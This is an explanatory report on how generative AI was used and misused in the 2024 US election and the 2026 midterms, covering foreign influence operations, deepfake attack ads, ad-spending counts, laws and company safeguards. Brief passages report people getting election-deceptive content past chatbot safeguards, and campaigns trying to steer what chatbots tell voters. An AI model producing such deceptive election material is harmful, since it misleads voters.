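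These cases show that politicians tried to benefit from the liar's dividend, but not that they succeeded. Reporters checked both of Trump's claims and found them false, and Robinson lost his election. Politicians also dismissed embarrassing evidence long before generative AI, by saying that someone had hacked their account or taken their words out of context. To show that AI made denial more effective, a researcher would need to know how many people believed Trump about the crowd and how many of them would have accepted another excuse.

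The Brennan Center's larger worry is that repeated denials teach people to doubt genuine evidence in general. That could happen even if every individual denial failed. The effect would take years to show up and would be hard to separate from Americans' other reasons for distrusting the media and politicians.

### Foreign influence operations

Forty-five days before the election, the Foreign Malign Influence Center, part of the Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI), reported that foreign governments were using AI to influence the campaign. According to ODNI's *Election Security Update as of Mid-September 2024* (2024), generative AI was helping to "improve and accelerate" parts of these operations, but US intelligence agencies had not seen it "revolutionize" them.

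Russia had made the most AI content about the election, including text, images, audio and video. Much of it was meant to help Trump and damage Harris. China used AI to inflame American arguments over drugs, immigration and abortion, but not in any specific operation to affect the result. The agencies thought the danger depended on whether foreign actors could get around the restrictions in AI tools without being detected, develop sophisticated models of their own, and get the material to the right people.

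In August 2024 OpenAI banned a group of ChatGPT accounts linked to an Iranian operation known as Storm-2035. OpenAI's *Disrupting a covert Iranian influence operation* (2024) describes how the operators used ChatGPT to write articles for five websites, some posing as progressive news outlets and others as conservative ones. They also posted short comments through a dozen accounts on X and one on Instagram, and produced some of these by asking ChatGPT to reword other users' comments. Most of the posts received few or no likes, shares or comments. OpenAI rated the operation's impact at the low end of the second level on a six-level scale, meaning that it was active on several platforms but showed no sign of being spread widely by real people.

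OpenAI's *Operation "STORM-2035"* (2024) adds that after Microsoft exposed some of the websites, one user asked ChatGPT for an article arguing that the exposure proved Iran's cyber operations were more effective than Russia's or China's. OpenAI never found the article online. The company has an interest in showing that it catches abuse early, but the low engagement was visible on the posts.

Counts of deepfakes miss the use of AI to reword comments. For *Generative Propaganda* (2025), Daepp, Cuevas and colleagues interviewed 72 people in Taiwan and India, including fact-checkers, officials and political consultants. In both places, deception was neither the main reason for using AI nor the main way it had an effect. Taiwanese fact-checkers and officials worried more about operators using AI to reword the same message many times, which makes a view seem more widely held than it is and the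 operators' activity harder to detect. The interviews show what practitioners noticed, not how voters reacted, and they come from countries whose media and politics differ from those of the United States.

A Russian group went further than the Iranians in building its own equipment. According to the U.S. Treasury's *Treasury Sanctions Entities in Iran and Russia That Attempted to Interfere*, the Center for Geopolitical Expertise in Moscow worked with the GRU, Russia's military intelligence agency. The center set up a server for its AI tools so that foreign hosting companies could not shut them down, and the GRU helped pay the rent on the apartment that housed the server. The group spread its stories over at least 100 websites imitating real news outlets, so that each false report seemed to confirm the others. This takes much less work with AI, because people would otherwise have to write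 all the versions. The Treasury did not say how many Americans read the stories.

The foreign fakes that drew the most attention relied less on AI. Storm-1516, a Russian network that researchers at Clemson University had uncovered in 2023, specialised in videos of supposed witnesses and whistleblowers. In one, a woman falsely claimed that Harris had injured her in a hit-and-run accident in 2011. Michigan Public (2024) reported that the story came from a website posing as a nonexistent San Francisco television station. The woman was an actor, and the video was not made with AI. The network did use AI at other times. VIGINUM, a French government agency, studied 77 of the network's operations up to March 2025 and found a mixture of deepfakes and other videos, some with amateur actors.

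The fabricated accusation against Tim Walz, the Democratic vice-presidential candidate, is harder to classify. On 16 October a video appeared on X in which a man posing as one of Walz's former pupils falsely accused him of sexual assault. One post of the video had more than five million views before it was deleted, according to We Are Iowa. The real former pupil told the Washington Post that he had never met Walz. In WIRED's *Russian Propaganda Unit Appears to Be Behind Spread of False Tim Walz* (2024), specialists linked the campaign to Storm-1516. ODNI's *Election Security Update as of Late October 2024* (2024) attributed fabricated claims about Walz's earlier career to Russian actors, citing "several indicators of manipulation".

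The video may have been faked without AI. Hany Farid, an expert on manipulated media at Berkeley, told CBS News that he thought the man was an impersonator. Other experts disagreed, and Williams (2024), in *Deepfake or cheapfake?*, left the question open. Either way, the operation depended on a shocking accusation, a real person's name and accounts willing to spread it. If the Russians did generate the man's face with AI, they didn't have to find someone to play him.

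## Where the two assessments part, and what later evidence shows

Those who think AI misuse mattered little in 2024 and those who think it did real harm agree that most falsehoods spread without AI, and neither side has shown that AI changed who won. They disagree about what people mostly used AI for, whether laws and company rules limited misuse, and whether the 2024 election came too early to show what AI misuse could do. The November 2026 midterms provided new evidence, especially on the last point.

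### Ordinary uses of AI

Deepfakes were only one of many uses of AI in the campaign. In *The apocalypse that wasn't*, Schneier and Sanders (2024) describe more ordinary ones. They consider translation among the most beneficial and report that campaigns had begun using it widely. Three candidates in the presidential primaries, Asa Hutchinson, Dean Phillips and Francis Suarez, offered voters chatbots of themselves. Jason Palmer, a fringe candidate, beat President Biden in the American Samoa primary, partly thanks to AI-generated emails, texts, audio and video.

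Campaigns also used AI to draft speeches and fundraising emails, tailor appeals to particular donors, and coordinate canvassing. Pollsters used it to summarise opinion on social media and create "synthetic voters", simulated people who can answer tens of thousands of questions. Schneier and Sanders point out that most of this happens inside campaigns and largely in secret. They give examples but no count, and note that consultants are cagey about which tools work.

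Campaigns also had a reason to keep quiet about using AI. A November 2025 study by the Center for Democracy & Technology, cited in *AI ads skewed Talarico's words and positions* (Tuquero, 2026), found that campaigns were wary of generative AI because they expected the press and the public to react badly.

They may have overestimated the danger. *Artificial Intelligence in Election Campaigns* (Jungherr, Rauchfleisch and Wuttke, 2025) reports three studies of more than 7,600 Americans, run between April and June 2024. In the first, people disliked most uses of AI in campaigns and disliked deception most. In the third, which included 4,451 Democrats, Republicans and independents, the researchers told some participants about deceptive uses of AI by Democrats, told others about such uses by Republicans, and told a control group nothing. The named party's favourability did not fall significantly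 among its supporters or its opponents. Learning about deception did increase support for strict regulation, including a ban on all AI development.

Reading a short description in a survey affects people much less than weeks of hostile news coverage, and views of a whole party are harder to change than views of one candidate. But the result suggests that public disapproval alone will not stop parties from using AI to deceive.

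Because so much ordinary use is hidden, nobody can work out the balance of good and bad uses from the cases that reporters found. The 78 cases that Kapoor and Narayanan examined split evenly, 39 deceptive and 39 not, but no one knows what share of each kind reporters noticed. If they noticed one in ten deceptive uses but only one in a thousand harmless ones, since few people write news stories about a fundraising email, there would be 390 deceptive uses and 39,000 harmless ones. If they instead noticed one in a hundred deceptive uses, because deceivers hide, and one in ten harmless ones, because campaigns like to announce clever translations, there would be 3,900 deceptive uses and 390 harmless ones.

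The first scenario seems closer to the truth. *Political Advertisers Have Spent At Least $137 Million on AI-Generated Ads* (Greenwood, 2026) cites a survey by the American Association of Political Consultants in which 83% of political professionals used AI for work at least once a week, up from 59% a year earlier. Nearly half used it several times a day. These figures are from after 2024 and come from the industry's own trade body, but even a few hundred consultants using AI every week would produce far more routine uses in a year than there are deepfakes on any list.

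A proper count of AI's uses in the campaign would need a random sample of campaigns willing to open their records, and usage data from the AI companies. People would still have to decide which uses were good.

Important uses could also take years to come to light. Schneier on Security's *AI Is Changing How Politics Is Practiced in America* (2025) recalls that Donald Trump's 2016 campaign publicly scorned data-driven strategy while relying heavily on digital advertising and on voters' social media data, exploited through the firm Cambridge Analytica. Voters would also have no way of noticing the simulations described in Axios' *GOP campaigns go all-in on AI* (April 2026), which reported that Republican strategists were using AI to simulate how voters would react to events such as the Iran war.

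### Laws and company safeguards in 2024

If misuse was limited in 2024, precautions may be part of the reason. The FCC banned AI-generated voices in robocalls on 8 February, less than three weeks after the fake Biden calls. Sixteen states passed laws on AI in elections, many of them requiring a disclaimer on AI-made media published close to an election. According to Tuquero's review of the 2024 campaign, Meta required advertisers to disclose AI in advertisements about politics or social issues, and TikTok began labelling some AI content automatically. OpenAI barred political campaigns from using its services and stopped ChatGPT from making images of real people. It said ChatGPT had refused more than 250,000 requests for images of the candidates before Election Day.

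Daniel Schiff, the Purdue researcher, thinks these efforts worked. He told Tuquero that deepfake detection, public awareness campaigns and outright bans "all mattered". He also observed that no "massive eleventh hour campaign" misled voters about polling places. Nobody repeated the robocall on a similar scale after the FCC acted, which fits his view but is weak evidence, because there had been only one such operation before the ban. The investigation of Kramer could also have deterred imitators.

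The 250,000 refusals are also hard to interpret. Each is a single request, and one user can make a dozen by retrying. Many of the images would have been jokes. Anyone whom ChatGPT refused could try another image generator, and AI images were common on X despite OpenAI's rule. The number does show that OpenAI enforced the rule, but not how many deceptive images the rule kept out of circulation.

Reporters found gaps in the safeguards. The Washington Post got ChatGPT to write campaign messages aimed at specific groups of voters, but that was in August 2023, more than a year before the election. In September 2024 PolitiFact found that Meta's AI readily made pictures that could have supported the story about Haitian immigrants eating pets. Schneier and Sanders go further, saying the companies' bans on political use "didn't matter much" because enforcement was ineffective and use was widespread.

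PolitiFact's test showed a weakness in rules based on candidates' names and faces, because an image of an anonymous immigrant or poll worker can convey a false claim without showing any politician. The problem remained in 2026. *How AI muddies the waters ahead of U.S. midterm elections* (2026), from China's state news agency Xinhua, describes research in which the Brennan Center asked ChatGPT, Gemini and Grok for pictures of election workers stuffing ballot boxes and of large numbers of noncitizens voting, and none of them refused.

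Sceptics explain the calm differently. If deceivers could get what they wanted from cheap fakes and plain lies, then stopping them from using AI made little difference. Both explanations can be true, because a safeguard can reduce the number of deepfakes without reducing the amount of deception. If safeguards weaken, deceptive AI material should increase on Schiff's view. It might also increase on the sceptics' view, but voters should be no more misled than before.

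Comparing states could help to separate them. In 2024 some states had laws on AI in elections and others had none, so a researcher could compare how often deepfakes of local candidates appeared in each group before and after the laws took effect. This would need far more cases than existing databases hold, and it would be complicated by posts made in one state reaching voters in the others.

### Whether 2024 came too early

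People also warned of a wave of deepfakes before the 2020 election, and it did not come. Two false alarms are a good reason to doubt a third warning, but by 2026 the tools were much better and campaigns had become much more willing to use them.

The best figures come from the Wesleyan Media Project, a research group at Wesleyan University in Connecticut that tracks political advertising. It published three counts of advertisements that sponsors had made or enhanced with AI. The first two appeared in its *Cycle-to-date Total Approaches $2 Billion* (2026) and *Majority of Ads and Spending Are Pro-Republican* (2026), and Greenwood reported the third.

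| Date of count (2026) | Advertisements | Spending | From Republican sponsors | From Democratic sponsors | With an AI disclaimer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| May | 33 | $19.7 million | 70% | 18% | 48% |
| September | 164 | just under $80 million | 80% | 11% | 31% |
| October | 220 | over $137 million | 81% | 12% | 27% |

The party percentages are shares of the advertisements. Groups without a clear party and independent candidates paid for the rest.

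Some of the growth reflects better searching. In May the project found advertisements mainly by following news reports, looking for disclaimers and watching for obvious deepfakes. Its coders, who watch advertisements and record their contents, had just started. By September they were also flagging advertisements that looked AI-made, which the project's team then checked.

The change also affects the disclosure figures. Searching for disclaimers favours labelled advertisements, so the May count probably included many of them. The fall from 48% to 27% therefore doesn't show that sponsors became less open about using AI. The October figure is probably more accurate, but it could still be too high, because an unlabelled advertisement with one AI-made background is easy to miss.

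For the 2024 elections, the project had detected less than $50,000 of spending on AI advertisements. Rogelberg (2026), in *Political campaigns have poured $137 million on AI-made ads*, quotes Travis Ridout, one of the project's directors, as saying that spending had gone up from "about zero". The 2024 and 2026 figures are probably not directly comparable. In May 2026 the project called its AI tracking "a new line of analysis", which suggests that it had not searched as systematically in 2024. Fewer states required disclaimers then, so there would have been fewer labels to find. But the increase is too large for these differences to explain. Even if the project had missed 99% of the spending in 2024, the true figure would have been $5 million, and spending would still have risen about 27-fold by October 2026.

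The sums are what sponsors paid to run the advertisements, not what they spent on AI. They include the full cost of running an advertisement whether AI supplied only a stock shot of a handshake or made an opponent appear to say invented words. The $19.7 million identified by late May was equal to only about 1% of the nearly $2 billion that advertisers had by then spent on congressional and governors' races.

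After the election, Nieman Lab's *Political campaigns spent $187 million promoting AI-generated ads in the 2026 midterms* (2026) put total spending at more than 3,000 times the 2024 figure and said that Republican-affiliated groups were behind 90% of the advertisements. The 90% may instead be their share of the money, which was already 88% in October. For their share of the advertisements to rise from 81% to 90% in the last three weeks, these groups would have had to release about 200 new ones while everyone else released none.

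Schneier on Security's *How AI Could Drive the 2026 Midterm Elections* (2025) had predicted a year earlier that one side would do most of the AI campaigning and that Republicans were better placed to do it. Ridout attributes the imbalance to Republicans' more favourable view of the technology, which makes their voters less likely to object. Isabel Linzer of the Center for Democracy & Technology told Tuquero that the Trump administration's AI images had helped normalise the practice.

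Before the midterms, some consultants told NOTUS that AI would matter most in the back end of campaigns. One of them, David Kanevsky, did not expect it to "show up in ways that voters see in their advertising". AI did appear in campaign advertisements, although he may have been right that its back-end uses matter more.

### What the 2026 advertisements looked like

James Talarico, the Democratic Senate candidate in Texas, was one of the main targets. In March the Republican Party's Senate campaign committee published a video of an AI-made Talarico reading aloud posts the real Talarico had written on X. In June a conservative group, Citizens for Sanity, showed an AI Talarico in a dress, singing a parody of "My Favorite Things" about transgender children. The group's AI videos of him appeared on Facebook users' screens about 1.4 million times. His opponent, Ken Paxton, later ran an advertisement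 in which an AI Talarico wrote in a Bible with a crayon and delivered an invented monologue about God and gender.

Much of this material exaggerated positions that Talarico's critics already attributed to him, just as the 2024 deepfakes had built on existing stories. Talarico once said that the southern border should have a welcome mat and "a lock on the door". Citizens for Sanity showed him unrolling the mat for armed men and left out the lock. Paxton's side had been cutting the lock from the quotation without using AI.

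But the argument that old methods would have worked just as well is weaker here than for the 2024 cases. Without AI, a convincing musical number with a candidate's face and voice would cost far more than the few hundred dollars that Kapoor and Narayanan estimated for each of those fakes. Adrian Shelley of the campaign group Public Citizen told Tuquero that falsehoods like these would once have needed "a full movie studio".

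The video of Talarico reading his posts carried a disclosure in small, faint type at the bottom right. Hany Farid of Berkeley told reporters that he missed the label when he first looked at the video, according to KEYT. He also thought the video could deceive people even though the posts were real, because hearing a candidate speak the words "lands differently" from reading them.

The spread of state laws did not prevent any of this. FiftyPlusOne reported that at least 29 states had restricted AI in campaign advertisements by 2026, compared with 16 by the 2024 election. That counts against the idea that laws kept AI advertisements rare in 2024. The laws may still have discouraged the worst material, but many only require labels or apply only in the last weeks of a campaign. Texas, for example, bans political deepfakes within 30 days of an election, and Citizens for Sanity published its videos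 in June.

No federal rule filled the gap, and some company safeguards had weakened. The Express Tribune (2026) reported that Meta and X still labelled some AI content but had replaced professional fact-checking with notes written by users. Ending fact-checking also removes one of the best sources of evidence, because the low AI shares reported for 2024 came largely from fact-checkers' ratings.

### Whether the advertisements worked

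In May, strategists and experts said the AI advertisements seemed effective. After the election, however, Javaid (2026) reported for NPR, in *AI-generated political ads didn't sway voters but they're probably not going anywhere*, that Republican strategists thought campaigns were still learning how to use AI, after heavy losses "up and down the ballot". Talarico, one of the most deepfaked candidates of the year, won his race.

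The results show that heavy use of AI advertising doesn't guarantee victory, but they don't rule out an effect. Without the advertisements, Republicans might have lost by more, or by less if voters resented the ads. Campaigns also attack the opponents they fear most, so strong candidates may attract more deepfakes, which would make the deepfakes look less effective than they are. The strategists who spoke to NPR had just lost, which gave them a reason to blame inexperience instead of their candidates or their message.

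Other evidence is indirect. *Human-Made Ads Still Perform Better Than AI Spots, Study Finds* (Greenwood, 2026) describes a study in which consumers were more likely to prefer advertisements made by people. But viewers can absorb an attack they dislike, and Ridout warned that voters might do so even with videos they recognised as AI. In an October survey by the foundation of the consultants' association, 95% of likely voters said that campaigns should not use AI to make a video of an opponent saying something they never said. If Jungherr and colleagues are right, few of those voters would think less of a party that did it.

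An experiment would give a clearer answer. A campaign could run an AI-made attack in some randomly chosen areas, the same attack made with actors or ordinary footage in others, and nothing in the rest, then compare opinions of the candidate attacked. The difference between the first two groups would show what AI adds, which election results cannot. Ridout also fears that voters who see many such videos will stop believing anything, including the truth, and the experiment would not measure that effect.

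### Chatbots as a source of election information

By 2026 AI was also reaching voters who had seen no AI advertisements. In the survey by the consultants' foundation, only 1% of respondents considered AI their most credible source of election information, but one in five voters planned to use it to research a race on their ballot. Xinhua reports that about twice as many had already got election details from an AI summary in search results. Many of them would have seen the summary without asking for it.

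Campaigns have begun to respond. Run for Something, a left-wing group, launched a platform that tracks what AI models say about candidates and issues and suggests ways to change it. The Center for Campaign Innovation, on the right, studies which sources the models cite most often. This work could correct a chatbot's mistakes or fill its answers with propaganda, and a voter would have trouble telling which.
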